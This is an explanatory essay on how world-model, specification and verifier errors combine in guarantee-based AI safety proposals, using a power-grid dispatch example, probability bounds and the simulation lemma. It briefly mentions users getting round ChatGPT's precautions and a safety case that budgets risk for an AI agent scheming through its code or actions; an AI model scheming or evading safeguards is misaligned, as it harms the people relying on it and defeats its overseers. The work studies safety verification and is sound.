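# How error bounds compose in guarantee-based AI safety proposals

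## What guarantee-based proposals promise and where errors enter

Guarantee-based AI safety proposals aim to put a mathematical bound on the probability that an AI system causes harm. Developers today judge their models mostly by testing, in which evaluators set tasks and try to provoke bad behaviour. Under a guarantee-based approach, developers would describe the system's surroundings mathematically, define formally what counts as acceptable, and prove that the system stays within those limits or leaves them with at most some small probability. The method comes from formal verification, which engineers use to prove properties of software and chips.

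*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper, gave this family of proposals its name. It argues against relying on tests because a tester can always miss something. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of release. Good test results also become less informative when conditions change. A self-driving car's million safe miles are weaker evidence of safety once human drivers behave more aggressively around it. The paper draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

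Every part of such a guarantee is approximate. The mathematical description of the world is a little wrong, the written rules leave something out, and the proof method overestimates some risks. How these errors combine determines whether the final number is still informative.

### The three components

Suppose an AI system balances an electricity grid. Every five minutes, or 288 times a day, it decides how much each power station should produce so that supply matches demand. The example is hypothetical, but Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of the main funded programme in this area, lists energy-system dispatch among its possible applications.

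The system's policy is the rule that turns its observations (meter readings, line flows, weather forecasts) into instructions. The world model is a mathematical description of how those instructions change the world, including how power flows through the lines, how demand moves, and how often equipment fails. The specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, for instance that no line carries more than its rated load. The verifier is the procedure that proves, or bounds, how well the policy meets the specification in the world model. All of this covers a fixed number of decision steps, called the horizon and written T.

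An appendix to the paper makes this exact. Let S be the possible states of the world, A the actions and O the observations. Write Δ(X) for the set of probability distributions over X, and P(X) for the set of all subsets of X. Then:

- a policy is a function π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A), from the history of observations and actions to a distribution over next actions;
- a world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), from a state and an action to a set of distributions over what comes next;
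- a specification is a function ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], which gives each pair of policy and world model a score;
- a verifier is an algorithm V : Π × M → P([0, 1]) that computes or estimates that score.

A guaranteed safe AI system is the four together, with the verifier's output inside some permissible set.

The world model returns a set of distributions because it has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. An engineer may know that a generator fails one day in a thousand, but perhaps nobody can put well-founded probabilities on how households will respond to a new tariff. The model can instead list the possible responses without weighting them, and the verifier then has to check the policy against every one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for human behaviour in general, since an accurate and readable model of people is probably too much to hope for.

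For a bound on harm, the natural choice of score is the probability that the policy follows the written rules over the whole horizon, using the lowest such probability when the model allows more than one. The verified risk, v, is one minus the lowest score that the verifier does not rule out.

This definition is stated entirely relative to m and doesn't mention the real grid. The paper's informal definition links the two by requiring the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. But a model either meets this condition or fails it, and the definition doesn't measure how close a model comes to meeting it.

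### Which levels give a number

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, open to checks against human-made ones | Natural language, with a black-box AI as interpreter | Standardised tests |
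| 3 | Causal models after a full audit by experts | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract physical law | Logic, with neural networks standing for human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
| 5 | None; the rules must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all under human audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
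| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 together |
| 8 | | | Level 7 with a known error after finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to check |

For the verifier, Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10, which are the levels that give a usable v. At levels 6 and 7, the answer eventually becomes correct, but nobody knows how far off it is at any given time.

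Specifications at level 3 and above are formal enough to compute v against. But no level gives a way to calculate the specification gap η, the probability of behaviour that satisfies the written rules but is still unacceptable. Calculating η would require a formal account of what people find unacceptable, and that account would itself be a better specification. Level 7 makes η zero by definition, but this doesn't help anyone write such a specification.

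For a world model, the key quantity is the per-step model error ε, the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the model's next-step prediction and the truth. A level 1 simulator's average error on past data can be measured, but the average can hide a very large error in a rare state. At levels 2 and 3 the verifier can weigh rival models by their probability, which helps only if one of them is close to the truth. A level 4 model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it permits everything the real system can do and possibly more, and this makes v looser instead of adding an ε. Level 5 has no model error, but few interesting rules can be proved there. For example, one can prove that in every possible world the dispatch program never orders a station above its rated output, but not that customers will always have power.

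### The stricter variant

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already proposed a stricter standard. Their provably compliant system is hardware, software or a social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification, with no allowance for a small probability of failure. Programs would carry their own proofs, and chips would not run a program without one. Neural networks might discover the algorithms and the proofs, but the deployed code would generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. In a talk the same year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said "provable" means that the laws of physics rule the harm out.

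Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is likely the only safe path. Their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find that way. This is persuasive for the machine that the axioms describe, but a real chip heats up, ages and leaks signals, and the proof covers those effects only as far as the axioms include them. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of open problems includes bounding the error from treating a physical device as a computation, and proving that bad outcomes have probabilities below stated limits. So the strict variant can set v to zero, but it still needs an ε.

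### One error in each stage

The first source of error is the world model. Engineers fitted the grid's demand model to years in which few homes had electric heating. Now many do, and on cold evenings the heaters switch on together. The model gives a 0.1% chance that demand exceeds the reserve in the next five minutes, but the true chance is 0.3%. The proof may be flawless and still understate the risk, because it relies on a model of last decade's grid.

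The specification can be wrong even when the model is perfect. For example, the rules might allow the system to cut off some customers in an emergency, provided the total stays under a limit, but omit that one of the cables feeds a hospital. If the system cuts that cable, the outcome is unacceptable, even though the system followed every written rule and the verifier was right to approve the policy.

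Errors can also enter through the proof. It may be loose, as when the method assumes the worst wind, demand and line failure all at once and arrives at a risk of 2% when the true figure within the model is 0.01%. Or it may be mistaken, because the proof checker has a bug or because someone verified last month's version of the software. A loose proof makes the guarantee less useful, whereas a mistaken one can make it false. A buggy checker is probably the easiest of all these errors to guard against. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the MetaMath proof system that takes about 300 lines of Python. People can check that much code by reading it, which they can't do for the demand of several million households.

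### Some tools from probability

To put a number on a wrong demand model, one needs a distance between two probability distributions. The usual choice in this field is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The sum applies to distributions over separate outcomes. Suppose the model gives low, normal and high demand probabilities of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, and the true values are 0.20, 0.72 and 0.08. The distance is 0.03, so the model's probability for any event is within 0.03 of the true one. This is useful for safety work because "the policy breaks a rule" is an event, so a bound on the distance also limits the model's error in the probability of a violation.

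This distance does not reflect how much an error matters, though. If the model is certain that demand will be 30,000 megawatts and demand is certain to be 30,001, the distance is 1, the largest possible, even though no operator would notice the error. With a distance of only 0.001, a disaster to which the model assigns probability zero could still happen in one step in a thousand. At one step every five minutes, that is about once every three and a half days.

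If two distributions are ε apart in this distance, one can draw an outcome from each in a linked way so that the two outcomes differ with probability ε. This is why people can describe a model as "wrong with probability ε" at a step.

The union bound is a simpler rule, under which the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of two power lines has a 1% chance of failing today, the chance that at least one fails is at most 2%, even if the same storm threatens both. Multiplying probabilities requires a stronger assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that two redundant components, each failing at a rate of at most 1/n, fail together at a rate of at most 1/n² if the failures are independent. If one storm could knock out both components, the 1/n² bound might not hold. The union bound is the natural way to add up the errors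 of separate stages because it doesn't require independence.

An upper bound is sound if the true value never exceeds it, and exact if it equals the true value. In the example above, 2% is a sound bound on a risk of 0.01% but a poor estimate of it. Raising a sound bound keeps it sound, while lowering it may not, so engineers can err by setting the bound too high but not too low.

A sound bound can still be too weak to use. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 0.1% chance of a major blackout per year, and the analysis shows only that the chance is at most 2%. That bound is true and informative, but it doesn't show that the grid meets the regulator's limit. If the errors of the various stages instead add up to 1.3, the bound is vacuous, because a probability is never more than 1 and the bound would therefore hold for any grid, however it was run. In practice, a bound normally becomes too weak to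 use long before it becomes vacuous.

### The footnote on composition

The paper deals with the accumulation of errors in a footnote. It comes as part of a reply to the objection that the world may be too complex, or too chaotic, for anyone to model accurately enough. The authors answer that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens to match. As a very simple example, they take a horizon of n steps and a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. If a policy provably satisfies the specification in the model, then it should satisfy it in the real world with probability at least

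(1 − ε)^n.

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. Given that, it is right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε, and so on through step n. If it is right at all n steps, the proof applies.

For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the result is about 0.37. On the grid, a thousand steps last just under three and a half days. So if a policy is proved perfectly safe in a model that is right 99.9% of the time, the guarantee falls to about 37% over that period. Keeping it at 99% would require an ε of about one in a hundred thousand over the same period, and about one in ten million over a year, which is 105,120 steps.

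With the same figures, the union bound guarantees only that the probability of no errors is at least 1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0, which is vacuous. The footnote's formula gives a stronger bound because it requires the error probability to stay below ε at each step *given that the model has been right so far*, a condition the footnote does not state explicitly. For example, a model could be certain to make exactly one error in a thousand steps, with the error equally likely to occur at any step. Each step considered alone would have an error probability of 0.001, but the model would have no chance of completing all thousand steps without an error.

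The remaining 63% is an upper bound on the risk rather than a forecast of blackouts. The calculation treats every model error as a catastrophe, but reserves on a real grid would absorb most of them. However, the footnote covers only one source of error. It assumes that the policy fully satisfies the specification in the model, so v is zero, and it omits η.

The paper gives two more replies to the complexity objection. The first is that any safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, which seems right. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a planner needs to be right only about the course of action it picks, while a guarantee has to hold for everything the policy might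 encounter.

### Where the main funded programme stands

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027, was to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. It originally aimed to have frontier AI do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, nine teams in the programme were working on quantitative guarantees for such settings, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

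The plan changed that November. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities the programme had meant to pay a specialist team to develop. ARIA stopped selecting that team shortly before applications closed. In 2026 it also dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical projects, in which software controls physical processes such as a power grid, but the first-round projects continue.

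In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, revised the programme's thesis. The revision moves £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first field of application. Ammann also gives a political reason, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. The programme has kept to this direction since, and as of November 2026 its public page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a further call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a deadline at the end of October.

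This matters for the question of how errors combine, because verifying software requires a much simpler world model than running a grid does. In the paper's example of translating code between programming languages, the world model is a set of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do, and it doesn't have to forecast anything. We will therefore probably learn a lot from the programme about how much effort proofs take, but less about how ε builds up over a long horizon.

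Proofs are becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. As proofs become easier, Ammann writes, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The security researcher Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, doubts that these can ever be complete. He argues that specifications never capture exactly what people want, and that modern programs belong to systems spread across organisations that do not share their code, so any model of the whole needs dangerous simplifications. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful, at least about specifications. They expect AI systems to propose rules, criticise them and find cases where two candidate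 rules conflict. This could alert someone to the hospital's cable, but it would not show how many other omissions remain.

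## One bound for the whole chain

Besides the world model's error, which the footnote's formula covers, a guarantee about real harm has to count the risk that the verifier leaves open and the harm that the written rules permit. For a fixed policy running for T steps, the three add up:

P(harm) ≤ v + [1 − (1 − ε)^T] + η.

The probability of real harm is at most the verified risk, plus a bound on the probability that the model and the world diverge at some point, plus the specification gap. This inequality combines standard results from probability theory and does not come from any one paper.

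### Splitting harm into two events

Call the full record of a run, with every state, observation and action over the T steps, a history. Some histories break the written rules; call that event B. Some are unacceptable, whatever the rules say; call that event H. A harmful history either breaks the rules or follows them, so

P(H) ≤ P(B) + P(H and not B),

where P gives the probabilities of histories when the policy runs the real grid. The last term is η, and the hospital's severed cable belongs to it. This step wastes a little, because B also contains harmless violations, such as a line that carries 1% more than its rated load for five minutes.

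The verifier bounds P̂(B), the probability of a violation when the same policy runs in the world model, rather than P(B) itself. Since B is an event, P(B) can exceed P̂(B) by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole histories. But ε is a distance for single steps, so the proof has to turn a bound on steps into a bound on histories.

All this assumes that a finite history is enough to determine whether the system broke the rules. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the corresponding result for a logic of time-limited properties, such as "after an overload, the load returns to normal within twelve steps". Dalrymple and colleagues allow a wider class of specifications, including some that depend on what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Those can't be checked from a history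 alone, so the argument below doesn't cover them.

### Running the model and the world together

The proof uses a coupling, a linked way of drawing outcomes from two distributions. *Coupling* (Levin, 2010) illustrates the idea with two biased coins, and the same construction works for the grid's faulty demand model. It uses one number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, for both the model and the world. Demand exceeds the reserve in the model if the number is below 0.001, and in the world if it is below 0.003. This preserves the earlier probabilities of 0.1% and 0.3%, and the outcomes differ only when the number falls between these thresholds, which happens with probability 0.002. With two independent draws, they would differ about twice as often. No coupling can bring the probability of disagreement below the total variation distance, which here is also 0.002.

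Now run the real grid and the model side by side from the same starting state:

1. As long as the two histories are identical, the policy receives the same observations in both. Give it the same random numbers, and it chooses the same action in both.
2. Draw the next state and observation for the grid and for the model with the best available coupling. They differ with probability at most ε.
3. If they agree, repeat. If they differ, stop comparing and let each run on alone until step T.

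As in the footnote's calculation, the chances of agreement multiply, so the two agree throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. When the histories are identical, either both break the rules or neither does. The real grid can therefore break the rules only if the model does too or if the two have parted:

P(B) ≤ P̂(B) + [1 − (1 − ε)^T] ≤ v + [1 − (1 − ε)^T].

Adding η completes the proof. The proof also supplies the condition that the footnote left out, because ε is the largest error over all states and actions and therefore applies at any state the two runs reach together.

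The argument extends to world models that return a set of distributions. Then ε is the distance from the truth to the nearest member of the set, and v has to cover every way of picking a member at each step. If the truth always lies inside the set, as with a sound over-approximation, the middle term disappears.

Bian and Abate prove the same bound for Markov chains, which are systems that move randomly from state to state without anyone choosing actions. They also show that no tighter bound can be derived from ε and T alone. In their example, one system never reaches a marked state, which could stand for a blackout, while the other moves there with probability ε at every step. After k steps, the probabilities of having reached it differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^k. Such comparisons have to allow for some error, because under an exact definition of equivalence, an arbitrarily small change in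 one probability can make two equivalent states count as different (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024, *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, arrive at the same formula while studying discounted rewards in reinforcement learning. They track how much probability two distributions share. In the earlier example of low, normal and high demand, adding the smaller of the two probabilities in each case gives an overlap of 0.20 + 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.97. Each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the previous overlap. The more common method adds ε at every step, which gives Tε. Lobel and Parr attribute the difference to double counting, since the common method subtracts probability that has already been lost. Over a short run the two results are nearly equal.

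*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) contains a somewhat different sum, which is probably the closest published result to the combined inequality. He and colleagues propose to prove complete safety for one set of scenarios and to sample the rest in simulation. For the sampled part, they show that the real failure rate stays below a threshold if the sum of four quantities does: the failure rate in the simulation, the sampling error, the error from simulating the system, and the error from simulating its surroundings. The two simulation errors count only as far as they change the probability of failure, and they apply to whole scenarios, so no T appears. This can make the sum much smaller. But calculating those errors requires knowledge of how often the real system fails, which is close to what one wanted to find out. The sum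 also has no η, because He and colleagues take the function that labels each scenario safe or unsafe as given.

### Where η is measured

In the inequality, η is the real-world probability that a run with this policy in control, over the same T steps, both follows the rules and does harm. The share of harmful runs *among those that follow the rules* is at least as large, so the bound still holds if that share replaces η.

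Developers might prefer to estimate η in simulation, where a bad outcome hurts nobody. The same bound holds, and the model term still appears only once. Harm is itself an event, so P(H) exceeds P̂(H) by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T, and P̂(H) is at most v plus the simulated η. This works only if the model represents everything that makes a history harmful. If the model treats the hospital's cable as one more 20-megawatt load, people who review simulated histories cannot see that anything went wrong.

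Measuring η in reality is slow. Reviewers would have to examine about 3,000 days of operation, more than eight years, and find no harm that the rules missed before they could conclude with 95% confidence that η is at most 0.001 per day. Even that assumes the days are independent and alike. Records of human dispatchers would be quicker to obtain, but they describe a different policy.

### When the inputs are themselves uncertain

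So far v, ε and η have been known numbers. In practice, people estimate at least some of them, and estimates can be wrong. In a typical case from *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a security engineer tests a tool, such as a personal-data detector, on examples with known answers. The engineer then computes a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard upper limit on the tool's failure rate that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The remaining 5% is the confidence parameter δ.

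Suppose the claim about the model is false with probability at most δ₁, the claim about the specification with probability at most δ₂, and the claim about the verifier with probability at most δ₃. By the union bound, at least one is false with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃. The combined inequality therefore holds with probability at least

1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃).

Independence is again unnecessary, which matters because all three claims may depend on the same team, dataset or AI model. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use the same rule to combine three safety layers for an AI agent. In their example, a care robot's plan must pass a check against the robot's instructions and policies, then a check that the robot is certified for the conditions in the building. A controller then limits the robot's movements.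 If the layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three work with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. They warn that layers built on one language model may fail together. The bound still holds in that case, but it is pessimistic because it counts the same failure several times.

The δs are a different kind of probability from the bound on harm. If each δ is 0.01 and the bound is 0.029, the analysts can be 97% confident that the probability of harm is at most 2.9%. Anyone who wants a single figure has to add the remaining 3% to the 2.9%, which gives 5.9%. With these δs, the single figure can never fall below 3%, however small the bound on harm becomes. A small proof checker can bring δ₃ close to zero, but δ₁ depends on how much data is available to establish ε.

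### An error budget for the grid

Suppose that ε = 0.0001 and that, over one day of 288 decisions, v = 0.000001 and η = 0.001. The model term is 1 − 0.9999^288, or about 0.028, and the whole bound is about 0.029. This guarantees that the probability of harm is at most 2.9% per day. The regulator from the earlier example tolerates 0.1% per year, so this bound is informative but far too weak to use.

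A year has 105,120 decisions, which raises the model term alone to about 0.99997. The other two terms also grow, because each day adds another chance of a violation or of harm that the rules don't cover. If the daily figures for v and η hold every day, whatever state the grid is in that morning, the union bound multiplies each by 365.

| Term | One day, ε = 10⁻⁴ | One year, ε = 10⁻⁴ | One year, ε = 9.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
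|---|---|---|---|
| Verified risk | 0.000001 | 0.000365 | 0.000365 |
| Model error | 0.028 | 0.99997 | 0.010 |
| Specification gap | 0.001 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Total | 0.029 | 1.37 (vacuous) | 0.375 |

The last column uses the ε that brings the yearly model term down to 1%. Solving 1 − (1 − ε)^105,120 = 0.01 gives about 9.6 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly one disagreement in a century of operation. This ε is a thousand times smaller than the one assumed at the start, but the total is still 0.375, because the specification gap, which seemed small over a day, makes up most of the total over a year.

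To meet the regulator's limit, the three terms must sum to at most 0.001 over the year. If they are equal, the daily v must be about 9 × 10⁻⁷, and it is already close to that. The daily η must fall to the same level, a reduction by a factor of about 1,100, and ε must fall by a factor of about 30,000, to about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

Some safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, already divide risk like this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains one for a company called RobotCorp. It allows a probability of 1 in 20,000 for harms without human malice, split equally between mistakes and scheming by an AI agent, at 1 in 40,000 each. It then divides the scheming harms into those that reach people through code the agent writes and those the agent causes by acting on the company's systems. The shares for these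 two are still open, but the claim about code uses the full 1 in 40,000, which would leave nothing for the agent's direct actions if that figure stayed.

The budget also shows how gradually the guarantee weakens. If v or η is 0.00001 higher than expected, the bound rises by 0.00001. If ε is higher by the same amount, the bound rises by up to T times as much, or about 0.003 over a day. Over a year, that error in an otherwise perfect model raises the model term from 0 to 0.65. Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to any violation of an assumption, unlike classical contracts between software components, in which any violation voids the guarantee. The combined inequality weakens proportionally while Tε is small, but over a long horizon it weakens so steeply that it may differ little in practice from a classical contract.

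### The assumptions that carry the weight

The most demanding assumption is that ε holds in every state the policy can reach and for every action it can take there. If the model is completely wrong on one evening a decade, when a cold spell coincides with a failed interconnector, ε is 1, however good the model is on average. An average error is enough only if it is taken over the states this policy visits, and a new policy may visit states that past operators avoided. The state must also contain everything that affects what happens next. If a transformer's temperature depends on the past six hours of load and the model tracks only the current load, the same modelled state can lead to different futures, and a single next-step comparison per state no longer describes the error.

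The bound depends on how ε is defined as well as on its size. Bian and Abate examine a looser definition from earlier work, which compares two systems only on certain groups of states instead of on every possible set. They build a chain of states in which each is within ε of its neighbours, but one end always leads to a marked state and the other never does. The looser test treats the whole chain as one group, so it accepts a system that moves to one end as a match for a system that moves to the other. After two steps, one system has reached the marked state with probability 1 and the other with probability 0, and this can happen however small ε is. Total variation distance avoids the problem because it compares the probabilities of every event.

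The inequality also requires the policy to stay fixed after η is measured. If the policy changes, ε still holds as long as the new policy stays within the states ε covers, because it bounds the error for every action in those states. The verifier can recompute v, but η has to be measured again. Suppose reviewers measure an η of 0.001, and developers then retrain the system to cut costs. The new policy might switch off the hospital's district because that is the cheapest way to respect the limit on disconnected customers, and the old η would not reflect that. The problem is worse when a search picks the policy from many candidates. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* explicitly makes a similar assumption about tools, that their failures are independent of what an attacker does. A failure rate measured on ordinary examples may be a poor guide to examples that someone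 chose to make the tool fail.

Finally, the verifier must be sound. Otherwise, the stated value of v can be zero while the real policy regularly breaks the rules. This assumption is the easiest to check because it concerns only mathematics and record-keeping.

### Why one perfect stage is not enough

All three terms are at least zero, so the total cannot be smaller than the largest of them. On the grid, a perfect verifier would lower the daily bound from 0.029392 to 0.029391. A perfect specification would lower it to 0.028. A perfect world model would lower it to 0.001, and the specification gap would then be the largest remaining term.

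Improving one layer can make up for a small weakness in another, but only until the improved layer is perfect. Three layers that each work with probability 0.99 all work together with probability at least 0.97, and so do layers with probabilities of 0.98, 1.00 and 0.99. If one layer works with probability 0.90, however, no improvement to the others can raise the guarantee above 0.90. Bensalem and colleagues make a stronger claim about their three layers, that no strengthening of one layer compensates for a gap in another, which goes too far as arithmetic.

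This affects where effort is most useful. Proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce, but they address the smallest term in the grid's error budget. It also makes strict safety targets harder to meet than they look. He and colleagues give 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the threshold for aircraft. If a regulator held the grid to the same standard, each of the three terms would have to be below 10⁻⁹ per hour. At twelve decisions an hour, that requires an ε below about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ and an equally small chance that the rules had missed something.

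### A weak bound and a dangerous system

Like the footnote's 63%, a yearly bound of 0.99997 is an upper limit, not a forecast. The model term includes every difference between the model and the world, whether harmful, harmless or favourable. Suppose the model gives a line a 0.0003 probability of failing per step, and the true probability is 0.0002. Then ε is 0.0001 and the yearly model term is about 0.99997, even though the line fails less often than the model predicts.

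Total variation distance also measures how well an observer can tell two systems apart. Bian and Abate imagine an observer who sees one complete record and guesses which of two systems, chosen by a fair coin toss, produced it. If the distance between the systems is d, the best possible observer guesses correctly with probability ½ + ½d. This probability is at most 0.514 for one day on the grid, barely better than chance, but it could be almost 1 for a year. So the yearly figure means that an observer might be able to tell a year of simulated operation from a year of real operation, not that the real year contains a blackout.

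The bound can be weak even when the two records are indistinguishable. Bian and Abate describe two systems that each end in outcome b or outcome c with equal probability. Chance settles the outcome at the first step in one system and at the second step in the other. A step-by-step comparison gives a difference of ½, and the formula turns this into a bound of 0.75 over two steps. But the sequences of visible events have the same probabilities in both systems, so the true distance is 0. The gap is less extreme in their worked example, a toy weather model. A simplified version of the model puts the probability of two consecutive rainy days within three days at 0.3654, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact answer is 0.3658, so the real error is about a seventh of the guaranteed maximum.

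The other extreme is the system that moves to the marked state with probability ε at every step, although its model assigns that move zero probability. If the marked state is a blackout and ε is 0.0001, the actual yearly risk is 0.99997. This grid has the same ε as the one whose line is more reliable than its model predicts, and if v and η also match, the inequality gives both the same bound. Distinguishing them requires information that ε doesn't contain about which errors lead to harm and whether the system recovers from them.

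## How world-model error grows with the number of steps

Two fields have studied how far a prediction can end up from the truth when the model makes a small error at each step. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by collecting rewards, and researchers want to know how well the policy's score in a world model predicts its score in reality. In probabilistic model checking, software computes the probability that a randomly moving system satisfies a formal property, and researchers want to know how much the answer changes when they replace the system with a simpler, slightly wrong one. Results from both fields confirm that no bound based on ε and T alone can improve on the model term 1 − (1 − ε)^T. But both fields have also found questions for which a bound stays informative over a long run, or even an endless one.

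### The simulation lemma

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proves the basic result, now called the simulation lemma. The paper presents an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and builds a model of the states it has visited often. The lemma specifies how accurate such a model must be for its predictions about a policy to be trustworthy.

The lemma concerns a policy's value, which is its expected total reward. This total stays finite over an endless run because a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the value is at most 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. On the grid, the reward for each five-minute period could be 1 if every line stays within its rating and 0 otherwise.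 A policy that always keeps every line within its rating then has a value of 100.

Kearns and Singh's proof sorts the possible runs into two groups. Runs in the first group include at least one rare transition, with a probability of at most β. If there are N states, the chance of such a run within T steps is at most βNT, so these runs add little to the value. In all other runs, every transition has a probability above β, so an error of at most α in that probability is a relative error of at most α/β. The model's probability for the whole run is then right to within a factor of (1 ± α/β)^T. Setting β to √α keeps the error from both groups small. To predict the value to within e, the model has to get each transition probability right to within roughly (e/(N·T·G))², where G is the largest total reward possible in T steps.

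With discounting, Kearns and Singh bound G by a multiple of T. Doubling the horizon therefore divides the permitted error by 16 and, by their formula, multiplies the required number of visits to each state by 256. These bounds were enough for their purpose of showing that the experience needed grows polynomially rather than exponentially, but a safety guarantee needs much tighter ones.

### The recursion behind the quadratic bound

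Later researchers replaced the accuracy of each single probability with one distance for each state and action. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the version now in general use. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them exactly right, then

value error ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

Papers in this field usually state the error as an L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. An L1 error of 0.02 is therefore an ε of 0.01.

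The proof looks one step ahead. Let D be the largest difference, over all starting states, between the policy's value in the model and its value in reality. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the value of the next state, so the two can disagree in two ways:

1. The model may send some probability to the wrong next state. It misplaces at most ε, and moving that much probability from the best possible state to the worst changes the value by at most ε/(1 − γ).
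2. Even from the same next state, the model and reality may disagree about everything that follows, by at most D.

Both disagreements lie one step in the future, so both are multiplied by γ. This gives D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is the most that a single wrong transition can change the total discounted reward. The other is the effective number of steps at which the model can make such an error. Doubling this effective horizon therefore makes the bound about four times as large.

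The classic version of the lemma assumes the policy depends only on the current state, but the policies that Dalrymple and colleagues define can use the whole history of observations and actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to such policies, and to models that also mispredict rewards.

### Why the older bound overcounts

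The recursion contains the double counting that Lobel and Parr identified, because it adds a fresh ε at every step. With ε = 0.01, it has misplaced all of the probability after 100 steps and twice as much as exists after 200. By their count of the overlap, the model and reality still share at least 36% of their probability after 100 steps, and at least 13% after 200. Adding up the lost overlap, with the discount, gives

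value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

For γ = 0.99, where the value can't exceed 100, the two bounds are:

| ε | L1 error | Older bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 198 (vacuous) | 66.4 |

At ε = 0.01, the older bound guarantees almost none of the value of a policy that scores 100 in the model, while the exact bound guarantees about half. At ε = 0.0001, the two hardly differ, because the older bound is the best linear approximation to the exact one when errors are small, as Lobel and Parr show. As a share of the maximum value, the older bound is x and the exact bound is x/(1 + x), where x = γε/(1 − γ). The two are far apart only when x is large, and then even the exact bound is too weak for a safety guarantee, so the improvement adds little to a safety case.

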